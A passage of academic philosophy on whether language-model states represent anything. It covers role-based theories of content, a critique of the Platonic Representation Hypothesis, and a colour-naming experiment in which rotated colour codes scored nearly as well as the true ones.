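Geiger and colleagues assumed that the inputs had contents. Harding avoids the issue differently, by considering only properties of the text, such as parts of speech. Some philosophers hold that a state's content is its role within the system. Harding notes that, to account for contents about the world, these philosophers must either add something that fixes reference or count connections beyond the model as part of the role.

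Landau and Keren raise the same difficulty for a more ambitious claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024. According to this hypothesis, large models with different designs and training data come to represent things in similar ways because they are all approaching a single underlying reality. The evidence comes from comparing how models arrange their inputs. If two models both give similar activations to pictures of dogs and wolves and quite different ones to pictures of cars, their arrangements match. Landau and Keren reply that such a match may show the models organise information in the same way, but it does not settle what any state represents or which cases count as errors.

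A 2022 study that Yetman reports shows that the relations between colours do little by themselves to settle which code each colour name goes with. Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples that paired colour names with codes for the amounts of red, green and blue, then tested it on codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time. The figure was 36 per cent when they rotated the whole set of codes, so that every name went with a new code but the relations between colours stayed the same. It was 13 per cent when they shuffled the codes at random.

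Yetman takes this as evidence that the model was using the structure of the colours rather than looking up memorised pairs. But the same structure fitted the true codes and the rotated ones about equally well, so the structure alone cannot determine whether a state stands for orange or for the colour that has taken orange's place.

Experiments on activations also cannot distinguish identical networks with different training histories, because every intervention would have the same result in both. Anyone who holds that content depends on history would have to experiment on training instead.
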